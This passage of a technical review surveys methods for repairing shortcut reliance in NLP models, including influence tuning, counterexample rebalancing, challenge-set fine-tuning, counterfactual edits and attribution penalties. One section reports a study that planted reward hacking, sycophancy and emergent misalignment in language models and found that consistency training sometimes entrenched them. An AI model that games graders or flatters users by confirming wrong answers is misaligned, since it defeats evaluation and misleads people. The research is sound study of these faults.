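If a cue appears twice, the diagnosis that guides the repair could miss it even though it determines the answer. Masking every copy at once would reveal the cue, since the output in the example then drops from 1 to 0, but the investigator would have to recognise paraphrases as copies.

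### Repair through the training examples

Attribution can also trace a prediction to training examples instead of words. *Influence Tuning* (Han and Tsvetkov, 2021) measures a training example's influence on a prediction by comparing two gradients, one for the training example and one for the example being predicted. Each gradient shows how the model's parameters would change to fit that example better. The score is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

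They trained BERT to distinguish short sentences from long ones and put "Negative." or "Positive." at the start of each. The prefix matched the label 90% of the time in training and 50% in testing. Take a long sentence that starts with "Positive." If the model ignores prefixes, other long sentences should influence it equally whichever prefix they have. In the faulty model, those with the same prefix had more influence. The repair adds a penalty on this difference:

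$$\mathcal{J} = \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathcal{I}(z_{A_i}, z) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathcal{I}(z_{B_i}, z)\right)^2$$

Here z is the sentence under study, 𝓘 is the influence score, and all the training examples share z's label. The examples z_A also share z's prefix, and the examples z_B do not. Training alternates between the penalty and ordinary fine-tuning.

Test accuracy was 76.0% with ordinary fine-tuning, 80.5% with the repair and 85.0% for a model trained without any prefixes, so the repair recovered half of the accuracy lost to the prefix. The repair also reduced the difference in influence from 0.093 to 0.035. The model trained without prefixes had a difference of 0.019, so this was 78% of the possible improvement. The repair therefore looked better on the measure used in training than on the task.

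The difference fell almost to zero in each round of the penalty and grew again during ordinary fine-tuning, because the prefix still helped predict the training labels. A version that needs less computation, because it uses only the model's last layer, reached 82.2%. In a grammar task where the cue matched 99.7% of the training labels, influence tuning raised accuracy from 75.3% to 88.2%.

The method requires someone to know the cue and label which examples contain it. Labelling only 5% of the examples still gave 78.2% on the sentence-length task, although this average leaves out any runs that failed to fit the training data.

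### How many counterexamples a shortcut needs

A simpler repair is to add examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) measured how many of these examples are needed to correct a model's reliance on different shortcuts. They controlled which shortcuts worked by filtering real questions instead of inserting artificial tokens.

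They first trained models on questions about short passages that could be answered using any of three shortcuts. The models most readily learned to look for the answer in the first sentence. To a lesser extent, they also learned to find the sentence that best matched the question's wording, and to pick the only name of the right type, such as a person or a place. The image networks, by contrast, classified by the digit and ignored the vehicle below it. If a model has learned several shortcuts, removing the one it relies on most leaves the others in place.

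The researchers then varied the share of counterexamples for one shortcut at a time, keeping the size of the training set fixed. They treated a shortcut as repaired when BERT did equally well on questions where the shortcut worked and questions where it failed. This took 70% counterexamples for the first-sentence shortcut. In multiple-choice questions, it took 80% for relying on a word correlated with the right option and 90% for picking the option that shared the most words with the text. Higher shares lowered scores on questions where the shortcut worked.

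These shares are less extreme than they look, because a set with no correlation would contain 75% counterexamples. With four options, the one sharing the most words would be right only 25% of the time by chance. In a set with 90% counterexamples, however, a large overlap is evidence against an option. The repair had to teach the opposite correlation, which could itself become a fault.

At almost every share of counterexamples, scores for word matching and type matching stayed higher on questions where the shortcut worked. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that rebalancing alone isn't enough for shortcuts that are harder to learn. These questions may also be easier even for a model that doesn't use the shortcut, in which case equal scores are the wrong target.

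### Consistency training on 108 faulty models

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, carried out a much larger test on current kinds of language models. They used seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and planted one of four faults at a time, which gave 108 faulty models:

- For reward hacking, which means exploiting the way a task is graded, they trained on examples such as code written only to pass the given test cases.
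- For sycophancy, they used about 20 arithmetic problems in which the user gave a correct answer and the model confirmed it. The test was whether the model would also confirm wrong answers.
- For emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to broad misbehaviour, they used risky financial advice.
- For a spurious correlation, they used restaurant reviews in which mentions of "ambiance" went with positive ratings. The test reviews reversed this.

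They then applied seven kinds of consistency training. In five, the model answers new prompts and then trains on its own answers after they are selected, filtered, revised or scored. For example, one method keeps the most probable of three answers, and another asks the model to improve its first draft. The other two train the model so that its outputs, or its internal activations, match on prompts with and without a cue.

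The table shows the share of runs in which the fault became less frequent, and the average change in its frequency in percentage points. A negative change means the fault became rarer.

| Planted fault | Runs with a reduction, all methods | Own answers, 7–20B models | Own answers, 70B models | Matching outputs | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −9.1 | +23.0 | −48.5 | −55.2 |
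| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −1.8 | −22.2 | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | −0.3 | −25.5 | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +4.2 | +8.2 | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, and usually increased sycophancy. The spurious correlation is the fault most like reliance on a single word. Africa and Mani call the effect on it neutral, but the average includes large changes in both directions. Matching outputs reduced the fault in 14 of 20 runs and matching activations reduced it in 6 of 20, though neither result is clearly different from chance. In the 70B models, nine of ten runs reduced it. The 70B results are exploratory because the researchers trained only one copy of each faulty model at that size, but they are a reason not to assume that effects in small models carry over to larger ones, especially since reward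 hacking increased in all ten of its 70B runs.

Part of the benefit came from further training rather than from consistency. As a control, the researchers trained each model on its own single most likely answers, with no selection or revision. This reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, about as often as many of the consistency methods did. It did not increase sycophancy on average, which suggests that selecting or revising answers caused the increase. This evidence is weak because only one method differed significantly from the control in a direct comparison.

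Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens coherent behaviour and weakens brittle behaviour. On this view, sycophancy is coherent because agreeing with the user is one simple strategy, while reward hacking is brittle because it takes many forms. They found that the answers of an 8B and a 70B model differed about ten times as much on reward hacking as on sycophancy. This supports their explanation only indirectly, because it compares two models instead of testing how stable one model's behaviour is.

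They also explain why matching outputs or activations increased sycophancy when earlier work had found the opposite. The planted models were already sycophantic, so their answers to prompts without a cue often contained the fault, and training copied it. This is a danger for any repair that uses the model's own answers as the target. But in the paper's example, the prompt without a cue asks for a greatest common divisor and offers no opinion to agree with, so the explanation seems incomplete. The increase was also concentrated in models without instruction tuning. Across the five methods that use the model's own answers, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and barely changed in the instruction-tuned version.

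Two side effects make the successes harder to interpret. On a benchmark of forbidden requests, harmful compliance rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average score of 0.003 to 0.113. General ability may also have suffered. In one breakdown, models trained to match outputs or activations averaged 26% and 28% on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on which guessing gives 25%, compared with about 52% for the other methods. If these figures are right, some of the largest reductions in reward hacking may have come from models that had lost most of their general ability. However, a second breakdown gives much lower averages for the other methods, so at least one of the two must be wrong.

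### When picking the best-scoring answer makes a fault worse

Africa and Mani also derive a condition for when selection amplifies a fault. Suppose a method draws k independent answers to a prompt, gives each a score S, and keeps the one with the highest score. Let M be 1 if an answer shows the fault and 0 if it doesn't, and let η(s) be the probability of the fault among answers with score s. If η never falls as the score rises, then

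$$P(M(Y^*) = 1) = \mathbb{E}\big[\eta(S_{(k)})\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\eta(S)\big] = P(M(Y) = 1)$$

where Y is an ordinary answer, Y* is the selected one, and S_(k) is the highest of the k scores. The proof rests on the fact that the highest of several scores tends to exceed a single score. The chance that all k scores are at most t is the chance for one score raised to the power k, and this shrinks as k grows. Drawing more answers therefore never lowers the fault rate and usually raises it. If η never rises with the score, selection reduces the fault instead.

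For example, suppose half the answers score high and half score low, and the fault appears in 30% of the high-scoring answers and 10% of the low-scoring ones. An ordinary answer shows the fault 20% of the time. With three draws, at least one answer scores high in 7 out of 8 cases, so the selected answer shows the fault 27.5% of the time.

The proposition's title presents this as an "if and only if" condition, but the proof covers only the "if". Suppose low, middle and high scores are equally common and have fault rates of 10%, 0% and 20%. The fault rate falls and then rises as the score increases, but picking the higher-scoring of two answers raises the overall rate from 10% to 12.2%.

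In most of the experiments, η varied by less than 10 points between low-scoring and high-scoring answers, so selection should have made little difference, but the faults still changed substantially. When the researchers varied k for reward hacking in one 8B model, using a single answer with no selection worked about as well as selecting from several, or better. They conclude that the faults changed mainly because the training answers differed overall from the model's usual output. The proposition also describes only the selected answers, and a model trained on them may change more or less than expected from their fault rate.

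A developer can still estimate η before training by checking a sample of scored answers for the fault. A rising curve is a reason not to train on the top-scoring answers, but a flat curve doesn't show that the training is safe.

### How planted faults differ from natural ones

Planted cues are usually easier to separate from the rest of the input than natural ones. The tokens that Bastings and colleagues used had no meaning, so a model loses nothing by ignoring them. A natural cue such as "kill" has legitimate uses, and an experiment with meaningless tokens cannot show whether a repair would preserve those uses.

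A planted cue can also be easily removed to make a clean version of the input. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses attribution to choose which layer of an image classifier to edit, and reports good repairs of planted triggers and spurious cues with as little as one cleaned example. The method compares each corrupted input with its clean counterpart. If the cue is a user's confident tone, the message has no single clean counterpart, and someone has to guess how it would have read without that tone.

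The faults that Africa and Mani planted in language models were also added after pretraining, with a small amount of fine-tuning. A fault that developed throughout pretraining may be harder to remove. Planted faults aren't always easier to remove than natural ones, though, because a planted cue often predicts the label perfectly in the examples that contain it, and few natural cues are that reliable.

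Most of these experiments also plant or isolate one fault at a time. None of the repair experiments measured reliance on a second planted cue before and after the first was repaired, so they don't test whether one shortcut replaces another. None of them used models trained to hide their reliance on a cue from explanations, either. For such a model, an attribution score showing no reliance would be weak evidence that the repair had worked.

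## Fine-tuning on challenge sets and edited examples

The models in this section learned their faults from ordinary training data, without anyone planting them. Researchers exposed many of these faults with challenge sets, which are test examples altered so that models do badly on them but people do not. Researchers can try to repair the faults by training on altered examples too, but a model can do well on these without learning what the researchers intended.

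### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, use a small dose of this training to find out why a challenge set is hard. They take a model trained on an ordinary dataset, fine-tune it on up to 1,000 challenge examples, and test it on held-out examples of both kinds. They distinguish three outcomes:

- The challenge score rises to about the level of the ordinary score, which stays high. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that the original training data lacked variety.
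- Neither score changes much. This points to a weakness in the model, which could not adapt even after seeing examples.
- The ordinary score falls. The challenge set then conflicts with the original data in some way, for instance because its labels follow different patterns.

They applied the method to two small networks trained on MNLI. One challenge set added "and true is true" to the second sentence of each pair, which lowers the share of words the two sentences have in common and can mislead a model. Another added "and false is not true", because models associate negation with contradiction. For a network called ESIM, fine-tuning on 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of its original training data, closed over 90% of the performance gap on both sets, with little loss on ordinary examples.

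Fine-tuning closed little of the gap on spelling errors for either network, and a version of ESIM that also took individual characters as input did no better. One possible reason comes from simulations in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (2020), where added counterexamples seemed to help less when the valid feature was harder to extract.

On a set about numerical reasoning, fine-tuning on 100 examples closed ESIM's whole gap, but accuracy on ordinary examples fell substantially. A hundred examples are unlikely to teach a network arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that three rules that look only for the phrases "more than" and "less than" label 82% of the set correctly. The rules predict contradiction if neither phrase appears, neutral if one appears in the second sentence, and entailment if one appears only in the first. Fine-tuning may have taught the networks a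 new shortcut similar to these rules.

The success on negation calls for similar caution because the same five words ended the second sentence in both training and testing. A network could pass by ignoring that exact phrase while still treating "not" as a sign of contradiction elsewhere. The result therefore shows only that the improvement carries over to new inputs with the same phrase.

### A distractor sentence at the end of the paragraph

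*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) changed the cue between training and testing. It used SQuAD, a dataset of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, in which each answer is a span of words from the paragraph. The experiment added a sentence to each paragraph that resembled the question but did not answer it. For example, one question asked which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. The added sentence gave the shirt number of a quarterback called Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the model answered "Jeff Dean" instead of John Elway.

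Their method, AddSent, builds these sentences in four steps:

1. It changes words in the question, replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones.
2. It picks a fake answer of the right type from a fixed list, which has one answer for each of 26 types.
3. It combines the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, using about 50 hand-written rules.
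4. Crowd workers correct the grammar and discard any sentence that contradicts the true answer. From those left, the method uses the one that lowers the model's score most.

F1 measures the word overlap between a given answer and the correct one. Across sixteen published models, the added sentence lowered the average F1 from 75.4 to 36.4. When Jia and Liang added a randomly chosen sentence instead of the most damaging one, people's scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2.

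For the repair, the researchers ran the first three steps on the training set. They trained one copy of a model called BiDAF on the original and altered paragraphs together, and another on the original paragraphs alone. They then compared the two models' F1 scores on a modified version of AddSent, which put the added sentence at the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean" for people.

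| Test paragraphs | Trained on original paragraphs | Trained on original and altered paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| No added sentence | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Added sentence at the end, same fake answers as in training | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Added sentence at the start, new fake answers | 34.3 | 39.2 |

As the first two rows show, fine-tuning reduced the drop caused by the added sentence from 41 points to less than 5. But the gain shrank from 35.6 points to 4.9 when the position and the fake answers changed, so only about 14% of it carried over. The added sentences still resembled the question in the same way, so the model had not learned that a sentence about a different person or event does not answer the question. Retesting with the original AddSent would not have shown that the fix was only a patch.

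Jia and Liang suggest that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. Their test changed both the fake answers and their position, so it doesn't show which mattered more. Testing the old fake answers at the start and the new ones at the end would have separated the two effects. The model can't have ignored the last sentence of every paragraph, because its score on unaltered paragraphs barely fell, and some of those presumably have the answer at the end.

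Jia and Liang trained their model from scratch, but fine-tuning an existing model had a similar weakness. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BiDAF on 400 of the altered paragraphs, the performance gap between ordinary and altered paragraphs shrank by more than 60%, but performance on ordinary paragraphs fell by 7%. They also suspect that the model relied on the distractor's position. Their fine-tuning set contained only altered paragraphs, in which the last sentence is almost always the distractor, so the model could ignore that sentence without doing worse in training. This may explain why it lost more on ordinary paragraphs than Jia and Liang's model did.

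Other researchers looked for broader repairs. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) describes AddSent-Diverse, a later method that generates more varied sentences to keep models from learning superficial clues. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) instead used perturbations computed from the model's gradients. This improved ordinary performance but gave only mediocre relative gains on Jia and Liang's paragraphs.

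### Edits that change the label

The repairs so far add text that should not affect the answer. Counterfactual examples can also change the answer while leaving the cues alone. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. Classifiers trained on the original reviews had learned to treat "horror" as a sign of a bad review and "romantic" as a sign of a good one. The workers had no reason to change these words, so in the combined data they occurred with both labels and stopped predicting sentiment.

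The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of classifiers trained on 3,400 original reviews with that of classifiers trained on 1,700 originals and their 1,700 edited versions. The linear classifier is a support vector machine that uses word frequencies.

| Classifier and training data | Original reviews | Edited reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, originals only | 85.1 | 54.3 | 74.7 | 61.2 | 81.8 |
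| Linear, with edits | 83.7 | 87.3 | 77.1 | 66.5 | 87.6 |
| BERT, originals only | 90.2 | 86.1 | 80.0 | 79.3 | 85.3 |
| BERT, with edits | 88.5 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 82.9 | 89.4 |

The last three columns are the most informative, because nobody edited those texts and none of them come from the film-review dataset. BERT gained between 3.6 and 5.1 points on them and lost 1.7 on the original film reviews. A separate BERT classifier could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, so the edits left traces that a model might exploit to score higher on edited reviews. Those traces can't easily explain the gains on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp.

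Kaushik and colleagues also collected edits for SNLI. Some workers rewrote the first sentence of each pair (the premise) and others the second (the hypothesis). BERT trained only on edited premises scored 66.3% on new edited premises but 50.1% on edited hypotheses. BERT trained on half as many unedited examples scored 59.5% on the same edited hypotheses. This fits Joshi and He's explanation that training on edits teaches a model to neglect whatever the editors left unchanged. BERT trained on both kinds of edit scored 64.6% on edited premises and 67.8% on edited hypotheses.

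High scores on edited examples don't show that a model will do better on other text. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested this on MNLI, which covers more genres than SNLI. They trained RoBERTa on three sets: the 1,700 original examples that workers had edited, those examples plus the edits (8,300 in all), and 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples. Adding the edits improved accuracy over the 1,700 originals alone, but not over the 8,300 ordinary examples. If new examples cost no more to collect than edits, a developer would therefore gain nothing on MNLI by collecting edits instead.

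One likely reason is that an edited example repeats most of the original. The set with edits contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size.

RoBERTa also did worse on the negation challenge set after training on thousands of general-purpose edits than after training on ordinary data, or even on the 1,700 starting examples. This is the set with the phrase "and false is not true", on which ESIM had almost closed the gap after training on 100 examples with that phrase. Huang and colleagues speculate that the edits strengthened the link between negation and contradiction, an effect Joshi and He describe.

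### Looser edits

Larger edits might help if small ones add too little variety. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) generates them automatically. The method picks out the concepts in a review sentence, such as "film" and "source material". A version of GPT-2 fine-tuned only on text with the opposite sentiment then writes a new sentence that must contain those concepts.

Simple word swaps can fail to change the meaning. In one example, a reviewer writes that they unfortunately had to rent a console to play a game, but can't wait to buy it. An earlier method changed "unfortunately" to "fortunately" and labelled the result negative, although the reviewer still likes the game. The looser method produced a version in which the reviewer can't recommend the game.

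The researchers compared several sources of edits by training RoBERTa on sets of 8,173 sentences. Every set except the ordinary one included 2,203 edited sentences. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over 30 runs.

| Source of edits | Film reviews edited by people | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1 | 77.9 | 94.7 | 90.4 |
| Automatic swaps for antonyms | 94.2 | 77.6 | 94.2 | 91.0 |
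| NeuroCounterfactuals | 94.8 | 78.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 |
| Crowd workers | 96.1 | 80.3 | 94.5 | 91.9 |

The looser edits beat the antonym swaps in every column, but compared with ordinary data they added only 1.5 points on Amazon, 0.8 on Twitter and almost nothing on Yelp. The crowd workers' edits also helped less here than in the BERT experiment. RoBERTa may have had less to repair because it had more pretraining than BERT and more training examples in this test.

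Generated sentences closer to the originals usually gave better results, and removing the requirement to keep the concepts made the edits less useful. Adding more edits helped on film reviews, but accuracy on Amazon levelled off. Howard and colleagues checked a random sample by hand and found that only about half of the edits from the version in the table had changed the sentiment. The classifier improved even though many labels were probably wrong, so some of the benefit may have come from more varied text rather than correct counterfactuals.

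### Training language models on irrelevant sentences

Recent studies also examine the effect of distracting text on models that write out their reasoning. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated maths problems from a graph of quantities, such as the number of shops on each campus. They added quantities that the solution didn't need, then turned the whole graph into sentences. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on 30,000 problems of up to 15 steps, varying the number of irrelevant sentences. The table gives the percentage of problems in which every step was correct.

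| Irrelevant sentences in training | Up to 15 steps, with distractors | Up to 15 steps, without | 16–22 steps, with distractors | 16–22 steps, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 82.0 | 13.2 | 17.1 |
| Few | 64.8 | 67.3 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Many | 78.0 | 82.3 | 18.6 | 19.9 |
| Mixed amounts | 73.2 | 78.1 | 15.3 | 15.6 |

Training with many irrelevant sentences reduced the accuracy gap between clean problems and problems with irrelevant sentences from 46 points to about 4 on the shorter problems, without lowering accuracy on clean problems. Training with only a few reduced the gap further, to 2.5 points, but about a third of that reduction came from lower accuracy on clean problems, so choosing a model by the gap alone would have led a developer to the wrong one.

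Yang and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of the distractors matters more than their variety. But their mixed set varied only the number of irrelevant sentences, all of which came from the same templates, so it doesn't test whether varying the kind of distraction helps. The longer problems don't test this either, and the model struggled on them even without distractors.

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) used three kinds of distraction: random documents, random chat histories, and passages written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The training and test sets both contained all three, but the documents and chats in each set came from different sources. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers that the model generates itself. One version of the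 reinforcement learning also rewarded the model for picking out the useful information in the prompt.

The scores below are for prompts with the look-alike passages. Each is the harmonic mean of scores on 11 benchmarks, an average that low scores pull down strongly.

| Model | No training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | With the extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
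| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the score in eight of nine combinations of model and distraction. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites existing abilities. If they are right, the lower scores may not mean the models became easier to distract. Reinforcement learning with the extra reward raised the score in all nine combinations, though by much less in the larger Qwen model. They report that this training also improved results without distractors, so part of the gain may have been general.

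A repair can also fix the symptom that developers measured and leave some of the harm. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) studies models that reason more briefly when the prompt contains irrelevant text. The researchers fine-tuned a model on examples with up to 16,000 irrelevant tokens and tested it on maths problems with 16,000 or 32,000. The length of its reasoning returned nearly to normal in every test, but its accuracy was still lower than without the irrelevant text.

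### Unseen kinds of distraction

One way to keep a model from learning the distractors in its training data is to train it without any. In *DAGGER*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to represent Bangla maths problems as executable graphs instead of reasoning in free text. Irrelevant details lowered the accuracy of standard models by up to 41 points and that of reasoning models by 14 to 20. The fine-tuned models had overall accuracy comparable to that of the reasoning models and used 89% fewer tokens. Because they were trained without distractors, they can't have memorised the distractors' position or wording. But the method only works for tasks whose solutions can be represented as graphs.

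Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, instead keep changing the distraction during training. A single model both writes misleading hints for maths problems and learns to solve the problems despite them. The reward for a hint h on a question q is the drop in the model's success rate:

$$R(q, h) = \hat{p}(q) - \hat{p}(q, h)$$

If the model solves a problem in seven of eight attempts without the hint and two of eight with it, the hint's reward is 0.625. If the model solves the problem only once in eight attempts without a hint, the reward cannot exceed 0.125. The reward is therefore higher for hints that mislead the model on problems it can otherwise solve.

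They then tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on other kinds of distraction. The table shows how many points the distraction lowered the score, so lower is better.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| School maths with irrelevant information (GSMIR) | 2.96 | 3.05 |
| Exam questions with generated distractions (MMLU) | 9.39 | 4.91 |
| Science questions with generated distractions (OpenBookQA) | 19.03 | 16.21 |

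The cost nearly halved on the exam questions, although the model had trained only on maths. It fell by 15% on the science questions and did not fall on the school maths. Further maths training alone probably does not explain the improvement, because three other models, which other researchers had trained with helpful hints or corrections, showed no average improvement on these tests. A model given the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning would be a closer control, but the comparison did not include one.

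Fixed hints worked less well than evolving ones, even when the fixed hints were written by a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fixed hints lose their effect once the model learns to get past them. But they measured this difference on ordinary maths problems, so the result doesn't show that evolving hints also protect better against new distractions.

### How far the repairs transferred

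The table compares what changed from one training example to the next with what changed in the most demanding test.

| Study | Variation in training | Change in the test | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, negation | Sentence pairs, with one fixed phrase | New pairs, same phrase | New inputs |
| Jia and Liang | Added sentences, with fixed position and fake answers | New position and fake answers | New inputs, but very little beyond them |
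| Kaushik and colleagues, sentiment | Free edits by many people | Text from other sites | Natural data from other sources |
| Huang and colleagues | Free edits by many people | Text from other genres | No advantage over ordinary data |
| Howard and colleagues | Automatic rewrites | Text from other sites | Natural data, with small gains |
| Yang and colleagues | Problems and number of distractors | Longer problems | New inputs, with small gains on longer problems |
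| Lee and colleagues | Three kinds of distraction | Same kinds, mostly from new sources | New inputs, with reinforcement learning only in most cases |
| Zhang and colleagues | Hints that changed as the model learned | Unseen kinds of distraction | New cue types in two of three tests |

The clearest example of a narrow patch came from training in which the cue hardly varied, while the repairs that worked on new cue types or natural data used more varied examples. But the studies differ in model, task and training method, and varied examples were not enough in Huang and colleagues' test. Joshi and He's finding that more types of edit raised accuracy on MNLI is better evidence that variety helps, because they kept the number of examples fixed.

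## Penalising a model's reliance on named words

Penalising attribution is a more direct way to change which features a model relies on than editing its training examples. The developer names the features that should not matter, and training pushes their attribution scores towards zero. This requires no new examples, but the developer needs the right list of features and a score that reflects what the model actually does.

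### Penalising the gradient

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used the gradient as the score. They set A_nd to 1 if feature d should be irrelevant in example n and to 0 otherwise, then trained networks to minimise

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

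The first term is the usual loss for wrong answers, where y is the correct label and ŷ is the predicted probability for each class k. The second grows when the output is sensitive to a feature marked as irrelevant. The third, known as weight decay, keeps the network's parameters θ small. Ross and colleagues shrink the gradients of irrelevant features instead of enlarging those of relevant features, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant feature's gradient should be.

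One test of the penalty used images of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. Penalising the gradient inside the squares raised test accuracy to 96%, the same as a network trained and tested without squares.

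The strength λ₁ is hard to choose because a validation set drawn from the same data contains the same cue, so models that use the cue score well on it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equally large. When λ₁ was far larger than that, their network did no better than guessing.

In another of their experiments, small coloured images could be classified by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row, and the networks always learned the corner rule. When the researchers penalised the corners, the networks learned the top-row rule instead. The researchers also automated this by repeatedly penalising whichever features had the largest gradients in the previous network. On the digits, one round ended the reliance on the squares, although nobody had specified the squares as a feature to penalise. By the last round, some networks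 relied on the squares again.

### Neutral scores for identity terms

Liu and Avci brought the method to text and replaced the plain gradient with integrated gradients. Their training objective is

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{joint}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda\sum_i (a_i - t_i)^2$$

where 𝓛 is the ordinary loss, a_i is the attribution of word i to the "toxic" class, and t_i is its target. The target is 0 for words on a list of identity terms, such as "gay", "lesbian" and "teenage". For every other word the target equals the attribution itself, so the word adds nothing to the penalty.

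They trained a small convolutional network on 95,692 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, of which 9.7% were toxic. The penalty lowered the toxicity score for "I am gay" to 0.141 and raised the score for "I am straight" from 0.085 to 0.144, leaving the two almost equal.

For a broader test, they inserted identity terms into templates such as "Being … is wonderful" and "You are a moronic …". The table reports three measures. F1 combines the share of flagged comments that are toxic with the share of toxic comments that the model flags. AUC is the chance that a toxic sentence scores higher than a harmless one. The last column sums the differences between each identity term's false-positive rate and the overall rate.

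| Training | F1, Wikipedia comments | AUC, template sentences | False-positive gaps, template sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.728 | 0.885 | 2.77 |
| All identity terms replaced by one token | 0.607 | 0.930 | 0.00 |
| Penalty throughout training | 0.752 | 0.952 | 0.01 |
| Penalty added to an already trained model | 0.720 | 0.925 | 0.00 |

The last row is the closest to a repair. Fine-tuning a finished model with the penalty, for two passes through the data, eliminated the gaps in false positives and barely changed overall F1. But F1 on comments that mention identity terms fell from 0.692 to 0.660, mainly because the model missed more toxic comments.

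The test sentences almost certainly used the same identity terms as the penalty. If two sentences differ only in which listed term they use, replacing every listed term with the same token makes them identical. The gap of exactly 0.00 in the second row suggests that this happened for every term in the test. The AUC of 0.952 therefore shows that the repair carried over to new sentences, but not how the model would treat an identity term missing from the list, which is the problem that "murder" posed for the toy classifier.

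For the listed words, the penalty changed more than the attribution score. In the ordinary model, the embeddings closest to "gay" were mostly swear words. In the penalised model they were mostly neutral words, even though Liu and Avci had prevented the penalty from adjusting the embeddings directly. They acknowledge the drawback that the penalised classifier disregards an identity term even when someone uses it as an insult.

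### Keeping the meaning of the context

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, tried to make such a penalty more selective. They score a word w by masking it in many versions of the text, each with different neighbouring words that a language model has suggested:

$$\phi(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[s(x) - s(x\setminus w)\big]$$

Here s is the classifier's score for hate speech, x∖w is the text with the word w masked, and the average is over the sampled versions of the text. The penalty is α times the sum of φ(w)² over the listed words in the text. In principle, this penalty still allows legitimate uses of those words. Suppose "kill" raises a refusal score by 2 in half of the sampled contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half. Its average effect is zero, so the penalty is zero, even though the model still uses the word in combination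 with its neighbours.

To choose which words to penalise, the researchers fitted a linear classifier to posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech, and picked 25 group identifiers from its most heavily weighted words, including "muslim", "black" and "women". They then fine-tuned BERT on the posts with the penalty. To measure false alarms, they used 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing these words, assuming the articles were not hateful. The figures are percentages averaged over ten runs.

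| Version of BERT | F1, Gab posts | Accuracy, news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 77.8 |
| Listed words deleted from all texts | 63.4 | 89.8 |
| Penalty on plain masking scores | 64.1 | 89.4 |
| Penalty on context-averaged scores, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2 |
| Penalty on context-averaged scores, α = 1 | 66.7 | 90.1 |

The stronger context-averaged penalty more than halved the false alarms, from 22.2% of articles to 9.9%. Performance on Gab posts fell by 1.2 points, which is less than the variation between runs. Deleting the words reduced false alarms about as much but lowered performance by 4.5 points, which supports the idea that the penalised model still used the words in context.

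The articles are natural text from another source, so they are a harder test than template sentences. But the researchers selected them using the same 25 words, so this test also doesn't show what happens with words outside the list. Results were mixed when models were tested on hate speech from a different site than the one they were trained on. With the stronger penalty, a model trained on Gab fell from 42.8 to 39.2 F1 on Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, while a model trained on Stormfront rose from 53.8 to 56.8 F1 on Gab.

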